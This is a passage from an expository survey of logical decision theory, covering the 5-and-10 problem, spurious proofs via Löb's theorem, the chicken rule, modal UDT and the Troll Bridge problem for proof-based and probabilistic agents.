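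Suppose the designer, to save time, has the search look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs. This favours the spurious proof. In a variation where the long computation ends with U returning 0 instead of 10, action 1 is the right choice, but the agent may choose it because of the spurious proof. A test on that problem would not reveal the flaw.

Demski and Garrabrant say the same about their even-handed agent. If someone replaces the simple world program with one that provably behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious. Both arguments rely on informal comparisons of proof lengths, without working through a particular search procedure from start to finish.

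Demski and Garrabrant think the problem often remains even though real agents are never completely certain of their situation or their hardware. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can go through the usual reasoning within that 95%. An agent that is uncertain about its hardware gives every action some probability, but it may then draw absurd conclusions about the unlikely ones. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to bring all the troubles of damaged circuits, and it keeps going left regardless of what is on the right.

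### Agents that build successors

Slepnev's agent has to compare the action it takes with actions it doesn't take. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) asks whether the problem also affects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's "tiling agents", which build successors that may build successors of their own.

In its basic form, such an agent takes an action a only after proving "if I take a, the goal G is achieved". This rule is safe from spurious proofs because the agent does take a, which makes the premise true. If the proof system proves only truths, G must then be true too. This argument doesn't depend on what would have happened if the agent had taken another action.

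The same holds for a satisficer, an agent that looks for any action with a utility above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 7, it has to take the ten-dollar bill. But someone has to choose the threshold in advance. A threshold of 4 allows either bill, and with a threshold of 12 the agent finds no acceptable action.

The 5-and-10 problem can arise even for an agent that doesn't need to prove which action is best. Fallenstein notes that realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best, and describes a design he calls a "meliorizer". This agent has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove, within a time limit, that another action yields more. If the fallback is the ten and the alternative is the five, the agent may prove "if I take the five, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 1". It then takes the five, which makes the second statement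 true because its premise is false. Slepnev's construction carries over easily to this agent.

An agent that can rewrite itself has an obvious fallback, which is to keep its present code. A spurious proof that the present code does badly could then lead the agent to install worse code, even though its designer required a proof of improvement before any change.

### The objection that someone rigged the agent

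The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the result depends on an ambiguity. The Löbian proof needs the step "if P is provable, the agent takes the five". But if the agent stops at the first proof that ranks the two bills, a proof of P may exist and have no effect, because the agent may find a proof in favour of the ten first. The agent would have to prove that this won't happen, and the post identifies no way for it to do so.

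Alternatively, the agent may ignore every proof except a proof of P. The step then holds, but the post calls the result uninteresting. The programmer has told the agent to look for a proof of one arbitrary statement and take the five if it finds one, rather than to work out how to get more money, so its choice is unsurprising.

A reply on the same page says that the 5-and-10 problem is a test for decision procedures, not a problem about any particular algorithm. The test is to work out what an agent would be thinking if it took the five. The reply adds that failure is not inevitable, that one usually has to alter the algorithm before running the test, and that breaking the algorithm on purpose can be instructive. It concedes much of the objection by accepting that the failing agents are often built to fail.

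*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when one class of agents fails. These agents can use an oracle to check whether PA proves any given statement, so they never miss a proof that exists. For each action a, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which PA proves "if A = a, then U = u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

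Suppose such an agent tries the utilities 0, 5 and 10, in that order, for both bills. If the two recorded utilities are equal, it takes the five.

1. Suppose PA proves A ≠ 10. By explosion, PA also proves "if A = 10, then U = 0", so the agent records 0 for the ten.
2. Whatever the agent records for the five is at least 0. It takes the five, since it wins ties.
3. PA can formalise this, so PA ⊢ □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ≠ 10.
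4. The agent records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and takes the five.

If ties go to the ten instead, the same argument with the bills swapped shows that the agent takes the ten. This agent isn't programmed to look for an odd statement, and it would accept the natural proof about the ten if it got that far down its list. A programmer could start from 0 and break ties in favour of the five without thinking about either choice.

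The objection is still right that the failure requires the agent to be able to prove a good deal about its own search, and here the oracle guarantees that it can. Benson-Tilsen makes the same point about agents without an oracle. If every such agent could carry out the argument regardless of its search order, it could prove by the same steps both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

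### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov found a way to block the argument. Before the agent considers any utilities, it checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take that action. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a comment on Slepnev's work, Nesov originally worded the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

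The table follows the Löbian argument for the 5-and-10 problem, adapted from Benson-Tilsen. The agent on the left can prove that its search would first find a worthless value for taking the ten. The agent on the right applies the chicken rule and checks the ten before the five.

| Step | Without the chicken rule | With the chicken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose PA proves A = 5. | Suppose PA proves A = 5. |
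| 2 | PA then proves A ≠ 10. | PA then proves A ≠ 10. |
| 3 | By explosion, PA proves "if A = 10, then U = 0". | The agent finds that PA proves A ≠ 10. |
| 4 | The agent finds this proof and values the ten at 0. | The agent takes the ten at once. |
| 5 | The agent values the five at 5 and takes it. | The agent never compares utilities. |
| 6 | PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → A = 5 | PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → A = 10 |
| 7 | By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A = 5. | Löb's theorem does not apply. |

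To derive A = 5 from Löb's theorem, PA must prove that if A = 5 is provable, then A = 5 is true. Under the chicken rule, the agent would not take the five if A = 5 were provable. Checking the five before the ten complicates step 6, but PA still cannot prove the implication.

The rule commits the agent to taking any action it has proved it won't take, even jumping off a cliff, but the agent never has to act on that commitment. Suppose PA did prove that the agent won't jump, and this was the first such proof to come up in the check. The agent would then jump, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the agent moves on to comparing utilities. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* explains, the agent's commitment to defy the proof prevents the proof from existing.

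For an ordinary program whose proof search stops at some length, the argument only needs PA to be consistent. The program's run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove its result. If the program jumped because it had found a proof that it wouldn't, PA would also prove that it jumped, and so would be inconsistent. For an agent with an oracle, the argument needs the stronger assumption that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. PA can't always prove what the oracle answers, so it could in principle prove something false about the agent and still be consistent.

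### The chicken rule with a halting oracle

Nesov and Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle in Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent learns whether PA proves a statement by asking the oracle about a program that searches for a proof and stops if it finds one.

Slepnev wanted to get rid of the limit on proof length in his earlier agents. The limit was an arbitrary number that had nothing to do with the decision problem. Simply removing it would not do, because an unlimited search might come upon a spurious proof, stop there, and never reach the natural one. The new agent works in three steps:

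1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A = a, then U = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev tests it on Newcomb's problem, with the predictor running the agent's own code. The natural values, 1,000,000 for taking only the closed box and 1,000 for taking both, follow from the code of U as before. PA proves no other values. Suppose it also proved that taking only the closed box yields 42. The same action can't yield both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove that the agent does not take only the closed box. Step 1 would then make the agent take only that box, so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so the agent finds only the natural values and takes only the closed box. The same argument works for the Prisoner's Dilemma against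 an identical program.

Slepnev's main claim for the model is that it gives a precise meaning to "the best action" for an agent whose choice is already determined. The agent returns the action PA proves best, provided PA proves a value for every action. The agent's choice is a fact of arithmetic, but PA cannot prove it in advance, so comparing the actions is still meaningful.

The most obvious drawback is that the model needs a halting oracle, which nobody can build. The model also fails if even one action lacks a provable utility, which Slepnev says often happens in games with several players in different positions. In the comments, participants in the work say they have a good account of "fair" problems, meaning those where it is easy to prove what each action leads to, but none for problems that are even slightly unfair, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

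Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent appears to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the chicken rule or delete it. The rule is also hard to translate into probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero may only ensure that the action has an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The rule also doesn't protect an agent from Troll Bridge.

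According to *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, the rule doesn't block some spurious proofs. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. We might then prove from a brain scan that it will picture 5, without first proving anything about its choice. If it took the ten, it would have pictured 10, so assuming that it takes the ten leads to a contradiction, from which we can derive any utility we like. The post makes the same argument with a reliable predictor's forecast in place of the mental picture.

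This objection fails against the version with an oracle. If taking the ten contradicts something PA proves, then PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the oracle reports this however indirect the proof is. The objection works against an agent with a limited search, which may prove the false value for the ten before it proves that it won't take the ten. Such an agent should search further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about utilities. Another criticism in the post is that the rule excludes one contradiction without explaining what a correct counterfactual would be, and the oracle doesn't address this.

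### Modal UDT

An agent can get the protection of the chicken rule without having the rule in its code, simply by testing the best outcomes first. Slepnev presents such a design, now known as modal UDT, under his forum name, in cousin_it (2017), *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. His version lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows" and picks the action attached to the best outcome. An equivalent version goes through the outcomes in order:

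```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome follows":
            take this action
if nothing has turned up: take a default action
```

Apart from the default action, this is how the agent of Soares and Fallenstein that refused to pay the blackmailer makes its choice.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the best outcome is 10. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves "if I take the five, I get 10". If PA did, the agent would take the five and get 5, so PA would have proved a false statement. PA therefore has no such proof. The agent then checks whether PA proves "if I take the ten, I get 10". This follows directly from the code of U, so the agent takes the ten. A spurious proof that the ten is worth 0 could not change this choice, because the agent would check for it only after checking every better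 outcome.

This order of search has the chicken rule built in. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would then take that action, unless it had already found another way to the best outcome. The second informal version in *5-and-10* describes this as a failure: an agent reasons that it will never take the $5, that taking it therefore implies getting any sum, and that it should take the $5. An agent that uses only sound proofs can't reason this way, because taking the $5 would contradict its premise, and modal UDT makes use of this contradiction.

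Some spurious proofs remain. If the agent tests the ten first, PA can prove that it takes the ten, so PA can also prove "if I take the five, I get 10". In a comment on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein points out that such proofs are harmless because they arise only when the agent is already getting the best possible outcome.

Some agents go through a list of possible utilities for each action and record the first one they can prove. The recorded utility is always either the true one or the first on the list. Benson-Tilsen proves that if the list for some action starts with anything less than the best possible outcome, there is a world in which that action is best and the agent never takes it. The only order that guarantees the best choice in every world of this kind therefore starts with the best possible outcome for every action.

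The word "modal" refers to provability logic, a simplified language that contains □ and the ordinary logical connectives but no numbers. A tutorial, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, shows how to translate the agent into this language. The version that tests the ten first takes it exactly when PA proves "if A = 10, then U = 10". The code of U makes "U = 10" equivalent to "A = 10", so the condition reduces to PA proving "if A = 10, then A = 10". That proof is trivial, so the agent takes the ten.

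With more actions and outcomes the formulas get long, but the method is the same. A mechanical procedure can decide whether any formula of this kind is true, so an ordinary computer can work out what modal UDT does in a given problem without an oracle. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, if a problem's payoff provably depends only on the action, modal UDT can do at least as well on it as any other decision theory written in the same language. This holds when modal UDT's proof system can prove what the other theory would choose in that problem and what payoff it would get. PA alone may be too weak to prove this, so modal UDT may need extra axioms.

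*A simple approach to 5-and-10* independently proposes a similar remedy. The agent finds every function f for which it can prove that its payoff equals f(action), and it values each action at the highest payoff that any of these functions assigns to it. The true function is among them, so no action is valued below its true payoff. The agent could choose a bad action only if one of these functions assigned it a payoff at least as high as the best action's true payoff, but taking the bad action would then show that function to be false. This method requires searching through all proofs. Slepnev warns in the comments that nobody knows whether the problem comes back if the search stops at some maximum proof length.

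Slepnev also describes two limits of modal UDT there. He thinks the world looks like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to simple rules, and not like a formula of provability logic, and that a decision theory has to cope with such worlds. He adds that modal UDT is "single player only", because two such agents facing each other may both fail to prove enough about the consequences of their actions.

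Modal UDT can fail even against a predictor that uses proofs. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. Modal UDT then finds no usable proof for either action and takes its default action, so the programmer's arbitrary choice of default decides the outcome.

### Treating the output as an intervention

All these rules keep the material conditional and are meant to prevent its bad effects. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the conditional itself, and argues that spurious counterfactuals arise only because people substitute the logical "if" for the counterfactual "if" so that they can use ordinary proof systems. The commenter considers this flaw quite specific and doesn't think formalisms without it are hard to find.

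*a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* gives one. The world program no longer has the agent's code built in. It takes a program as input, runs it, and pays according to what it returns. To evaluate the ten, the agent builds a modified copy of itself that returns 10 in this decision and otherwise behaves as before, and asks what the world would pay that copy. Simplified, the code looks like this:

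```
def doing(program, action):
    return a copy of program that returns action in this decision

def A(self):
    search for proofs of
        "U(doing(self, 5)) = x and U(doing(self, 10)) = y"
    if a proof with x > y turns up: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The statements in this search aren't conditionals, so a false premise can't make them true. U pays 10 to a program that returns 10, whatever the original agent does, so a proof that it pays that program 0 would prove something false. The Löbian argument fails because taking the five no longer makes the damaging statement true. The search works even though its code is as asymmetric as Demski and Garrabrant's agent, with the ten as its default.

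A commenter on the post agrees that this solves the 5-and-10 problem but calls it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory). Building a copy with a fixed output has the same effect as cutting the causal links into an action and setting the action by hand. The commenter doubts that it will handle the harder problems that motivated updateless decision theory.

The agent must also know where it appears in the world. In the 5-and-10 problem, the programmer has already separated the agent from the rest of the world by making it an input to U. In other problems, a copy of the agent may appear in a predictor's code under another name. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that substituting policies into the world program would evaluate them correctly in problems like the 5-and-10, but keeps the conditionals about the agent's own action because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves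 by deduction.

Under the intervention remedy, the agent also loses some cooperation with programs that read its code. One example is an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. To evaluate cooperating, the agent imagines a copy of itself that always cooperates. The opponent would defect against this copy because the copy would cooperate anyway. The agent therefore expects defection whatever it does, and defects. The post accepts this loss and argues that an agent whose code is open to others should see no difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance.

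An agent that reasons by causal intervention does no better against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein work through this case with the payoffs used earlier. The agent treats the copy's action as fixed, with some probability p that the copy cooperates. It expects 2p points if it cooperates and 2p + 1 if it defects, so it defects whatever p is. The copy does the same calculation and also defects. Each gets 1 point, although the two programs can't act differently and would each get 2 points by cooperating.

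## Troll Bridge: when acting on unsound logic is punished

Modal UDT and the chicken rule block spurious proofs because PA is sound, but PA cannot prove even its own consistency. The Troll Bridge problem depends on this limitation. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, worked out the results. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, explained them in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and thinks the troll story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

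### The bridge and the agent

Crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent, and an explosion is worth −10. The agent can also stay off the bridge and wade through the stream, which is worth 0. In the pure-logic version, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent:

```
def U():
    if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if the agent crosses: return 10
    otherwise: return 0
```

The agent is a form of modal UDT, so it tests the best payoffs first:

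```
def A():
    if PA proves "if A crosses, U = 10": cross
    if PA proves "if A stays, U = 10": stay
    if PA proves "if A crosses, U = 0": cross
    if PA proves "if A stays, U = 0": stay
    otherwise: stay
```

If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's first test would succeed, the agent would cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. PA also proves the converse, that the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore stays off the bridge, even though hardly anyone doubts that PA is consistent, so crossing seems to be worth 10.

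### The proof step by step

Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, U = −10". To apply Löb's theorem, we must show that PA proves □P → P. Steps 1 to 9 take place inside PA, where "provable" means provable in PA.

| Step | Assumptions in force | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P is provable | Assume that P is provable. |
| 2 | P is provable; the agent crosses | Assume also that the agent crosses. |
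| 3 | P is provable; the agent crosses | By its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields 10 or a proof that crossing yields 0. |
| 4 | P is provable; the agent crosses | It is therefore provable that crossing yields −10 and also that it yields something else. U has only one value, so it is provable that the agent does not cross. |
| 5 | P is provable; the agent crosses | By explosion, "if the agent crosses, U = 10" is provable. The agent tests this statement first and crosses if it finds a proof. PA can verify all this, so it is also provable that the agent crosses. |
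| 6 | P is provable; the agent crosses | Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent. |
| 7 | P is provable; the agent crosses | The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10. |
| 8 | P is provable | Drop the assumption that the agent crosses. What remains is "if the agent crosses, U = −10", which is P. |
| 9 | None | Drop the assumption that P is provable. What remains is □P → P. |
| 10 | None | By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. |

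PA also proves, directly from the code of U, that staying yields 0. It doesn't prove a higher payoff for either action. If PA proved that crossing yields 10, for example, it would also prove, given P, that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent would cross on finding that proof, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore stays and gets 0.

Demski presents the proof in a different order, first assuming that the agent crosses and then applying Löb's theorem under that assumption. A commenter noticed that this is not valid in general. We can't infer "if C, then B" from "if C, then □B → B". If we could, we could take C to be □B → B, and PA would prove (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is a contradiction, this formula is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent. The order in the table avoids the problem because it discharges every assumption before applying Löb's theorem.

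### Eisenstat's original example

In Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which has no troll, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* traces the conjecture in its title to a MIRI workshop and describes it as an attempt to justify some logical counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs. Roughly, the conjecture is that Y would really happen if X were true, provided that "if X, then Y" has a short proof and "if X, then not Y" has only much longer proofs or none.

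Eisenstat uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's theorem to show that PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". Let T be PA with the extra axiom "A = 1 and U is not 0".

1. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would yield 0.
2. T proves that the agent's search succeeded, because the agent took action 1. So T proves that PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
3. PA can verify that the agent will find this proof and act on it. So T proves that PA also proves A = 1, and therefore U = 10.
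4. According to T, then, PA already proves T's extra axiom, and adding the axiom changes nothing. Since T proves that PA is consistent, it proves that T is consistent too.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. T is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the extra axiom and proves "if A = 1, then U = 0".

PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, "if A = 1, then U is not 0", because it can't rule out its own inconsistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat finds both conclusions intuitively wrong. One might be unsure what the agent would have received, but it would be surprising if the right account of counterfactuals gave the less plausible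 answer with certainty.

If the agent searches only for proofs of length up to n, the proof that action 1 yields 0 is still short, growing only with the logarithm of n. PA now also proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", because simulating the agent within PA shows that it returns 2, which makes the premise false. But all such proofs are longer than n, since the agent would have taken action 1 if it had found one. Comparing proof lengths therefore favours the wrong payoff. Participants at a later MIRI workshop revised the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version as well.

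### Staying off the bridge and expecting an explosion

Demski doesn't criticise the proof-based agent for staying off the bridge. The agent crosses only if it has proved what crossing will lead to. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. Because the agent can't weigh risks either, it has no good way to decide to cross.

The dispute is about whether the agent should be certain that the bridge would have blown up. Demski thinks it should be unsure. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* asks how the agent could be justified in relying on reasoning about crossing that implies the agent's own logic is broken.

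The error in the 5-and-10 problem was slightly different, because it relied on a proof that the agent would not take the ten. Here, PA doesn't prove that the agent will stay, and if it did, the agent would cross. PA instead derives the explosion from what crossing would reveal about the agent's search. The agent reaches a strange conclusion even though the chicken rule works as intended.

### Changing the agent's code

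A commenter whom Demski calls Stuart objected that the result depends on the agent's default action. If the agent crosses by default, its crossing may mean only that the search found nothing, which doesn't imply that PA is inconsistent.

The objection doesn't affect the agent above. PA proves that staying yields 0 and that the agent will find this proof, so PA also proves that the agent never reaches its last line. Eisenstat's agent, by contrast, tests only one statement before falling back on its default. If its default were action 1, it would take action 1 whatever it found, and nobody could infer anything about PA from its choice.

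Demski thinks the argument still matters. It would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, because a designer would need some way to choose that default in advance. We can also change the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. Under the assumptions of the proof, the agent then crosses either because PA is inconsistent or because it has reached its default. The bridge blows up in both cases, so the proof still works. With this troll, Demski can no longer object that the agent seems to control the consistency of PA. He still objects that the agent rejects crossing as a sign of its own insanity, and that it reaches this conclusion by a circular argument.

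The order of the tests matters too. Suppose the agent tests staying before crossing at each payoff. If PA were inconsistent, the first test would succeed and the agent would stay. So if this agent crosses, PA must be consistent and the bridge is safe. PA can prove this, so the agent finds a proof that crossing yields 10, crosses, and gets 10. The troll could stop this agent from crossing by instead blowing up the bridge whenever PA proves its own inconsistency, which an unsound theory can do even if it is consistent. The agent then proves that crossing yields −10 and stays. A suitable troll therefore restores the problem for both agents. Whether a problem tailored to an agent's code is fair is a separate question.

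### Is the reasoning sane?

Another commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sensible in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge blows up and the agent had better not cross. Demski agreed that this was a fair summary and that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he didn't think it was obviously sane either.

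Demski compared it to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by endangering the queen. The player rejects the winning line, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next moves. He argued that one should judge a move by working out its consequences, without first assuming that whoever makes it is incompetent.

The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that need skilful play afterwards, at least until the player knows how well they are playing that day. Demski conceded that this makes perfect sense, and that predicting further mistakes from a foolish-looking move is not in itself an error. He maintained that the prediction is an error when the move looks foolish only because of the predicted mistakes, and the player predicts them only because the move looks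 foolish.

It is less clear whether the proof-based agent reasons in this circle. It has an independent reason to stay, since it never takes a risk it can't prove safe, and Demski allowed that he might come to see this agent as closer to the sensible chess player. He considered the case much clearer for agents that use probabilities and can accept a small risk.

A further comment separates two uses of the same conditional. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but an agent deciding whether to cross needs to know what crossing would cause. Eisenstat similarly calls the reasoning "causally backwards", because the proof search causes the action, but the argument starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. Although this inference is logically valid, causal decision theory avoids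 it by setting the action by hand. Eisenstat says that we don't yet have a good equivalent of this for logic.

One participant suggested an agent that accepts only proofs in which the action causes the payoff. Someone else objected that backward reasoning is sometimes harmless. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. An agent might reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. But the agent doesn't need this argument, because PA can prove the bridge safe without mentioning the agent's action. "The bridge is safe" is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence, so PA proves it by Löb's theorem.

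### Controlling whether arithmetic is consistent

Demski also complains that the agent chooses as if crossing would make PA inconsistent. He compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory, in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following evidential decision theory avoids smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it makes the agent cross and also causes the explosion. A commenter objected to the word "control", citing an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can falsely prove that jumping is wise. Such an agent doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Demski replied that he doesn't think the agent really controls PA's consistency, only that it chooses as if it did, because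 it treats whatever its action implies as a consequence of the action.

Another commenter defended the agent. Suppose you reason in PA and see a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling. This would show that PA is inconsistent, so in a sense the ball controls PA's consistency, and so does the agent when it does something that its source code rules out. According to the commenter, you can say that no ball could behave like this only if you are sure that your logic is consistent.

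The reply was that this confuses two claims. For any statement, PA proves that the statement and its negation are not both true, so an agent using PA can rule out the impossible ball. But PA can't prove ¬□⊥, the claim that no PA proof of a contradiction exists. The agent can therefore be sure that the world contains no contradictions but unsure whether PA proves one.

According to Demski, some proponents of proof-based decision theory accept that an action can control PA's consistency in this problem, and conclude that the agent reasons well and the problem is unfair. Demski thinks that whether Troll Bridge counts against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something it controls.

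### Proofs that pass through a contradiction

In 2021 Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where a commenter called Archimedes questioned whether the problem is well posed. Archimedes argued that if PA is inconsistent, mathematics collapses and the agent shouldn't cross. If PA is consistent, the argument continued, the agent can't prove that crossing yields −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Archimedes was suspicious of any proof that uses the inconsistency of PA as a key step.

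But the proof derives PA's inconsistency from two assumptions and then drops both, so it doesn't claim that PA is inconsistent. Ordinary logic allows any assumption, including one that contradicts an earlier assumption. To prove "if A, then not-not-A", for example, we assume A, then assume not-A, and derive a contradiction. A logic that banned such assumptions would lose this elementary proof. Archimedes' rule would therefore require a very nonstandard logic, and nobody in the exchange showed how to build one that still supports normal reasoning.

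Archimedes also tried to show that the same method proves an absurdity, that crossing implies 1 = 2. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2", and suppose the agent crosses. PA is then inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" within PA, and the conclusion is supposed to follow by Löb's theorem. The argument has a gap because its assumptions give only □(1 = 2), meaning that PA *proves* 1 = 2, while Löb's theorem needs 1 = 2 itself. In Troll Bridge, the troll supplies the corresponding step by blowing up the bridge if PA proves a contradiction, so U really is −10.

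A different nonstandard logic might do without Löb's theorem altogether. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for such logics to describe knowledge and belief, reading □P as "the agent knows P" or "the agent believes P". Löb's theorem is a problem for the standard logic of knowledge, which assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, so □P → P holds for every P. Together with Löb's theorem, this implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false.

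According to Ahrenbach, the theorem depends on self-referential sentences and versions of the three Löb conditions. People can reason about self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach expects advanced artificial agents to do so too, so a realistic logic has to allow such sentences. Two of the conditions hold in all the usual logics of knowledge and belief. The remaining one, □P → □□P, means that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, and a designer could drop this condition.

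Without that condition, the Troll Bridge proof would fail at step 5, where PA verifies that the agent's search succeeds, and at step 10, which relies on Löb's theorem, because the proof of that theorem also uses the condition. But when □ means provability in PA, the condition is a theorem, so a designer cannot remove it. Demski keeps ordinary logic and proposes changing how the agent uses the proof, so that the agent could still expect crossing to turn out well even after proving that it leads to an explosion.

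## Troll Bridge for agents that use probabilities or learn

The proof-based agent stays off the bridge because it can't prove that PA is consistent and has no way to take a small risk. An agent that uses probabilities can take that risk. If it thought PA was 99% likely to be consistent, it could value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and cross.

Probabilities help with the related problem of whether an agent will keep its properties over time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In *Troll Bridge*, however, Demski gives a version of the bridge problem in which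 an agent that uses probabilities also doesn't cross.

### The agent, the troll and the proof

Write P(x) for the probability that the agent assigns to x. Demski assumes that these probabilities respect logic, so the agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and 1 to anything its logic proves. The agent follows evidential decision theory, with a safeguard:

```
def A():
    if P(A crosses) = 0: cross
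    if P(A stays) = 0: stay
    if the expected utility given crossing is higher
            than the expected utility given staying: cross
    otherwise: stay
```

The first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. They cover the cases in which an action has probability 0 and its expected utility is undefined. The troll treats the first line as the dumb reason, so it blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of that line. The payoffs are still 10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying.

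Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The agent's logic can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if P(A crosses) = 0 or crossing has the higher expected utility.
3. Since Q is provable, the agent is certain of Q. If P(A crosses) is above 0, the expected utility of crossing is therefore −10, which is less than the 0 it gets for staying. So the agent did not cross for the sake of expected utility.
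4. Hence P(A crosses) = 0, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. Dropping the assumption that the agent crosses leaves Q. The logic has now proved □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent is therefore certain of Q, so it values crossing at −10 and stays. It never acts on the dangerous first line, provided that it assigns probability 0 only to statements its logic refutes. If P(A crosses) were 0, its logic would have refuted "A crosses", and the agent would then have crossed.

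The sizes of the payoffs make almost no difference. Suppose the agent loses only 0.000001 in an explosion and still gains 10 from a safe crossing. If p is the probability of an explosion, crossing has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p, which is positive unless p is above about 0.9999999. Even an agent that thought an explosion 99% likely should cross, for an expected gain of about 0.1. But step 3 requires only that an explosion be worse than staying, so the proof still works, and the agent sets p to 1 and stays.

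This makes the case worse than the pure-logic one, where the agent had a defensible reason not to cross. Here the agent is certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, however unlikely it thought a fault in its logic to be. An agent that can weigh risks should be unsure whether its logic is sound, and cross if the odds are good. Making the agent cross when the two values are equal doesn't help, because Demski then has the troll blow up the bridge in that case as well, and the same proof works.

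### The Smoking Lesion

This version strengthens the comparison with the Smoking Lesion, and Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, the agent avoids an action because taking it would be evidence of an existing defect, either a lesion that harms its health or a fault in its logic, although avoiding the action does not remove the defect.

The proof-based agent does the same thing without probabilities. It adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, as it would with an observation. Demski therefore regards proof-based decision theory as close to a version of evidential decision theory.

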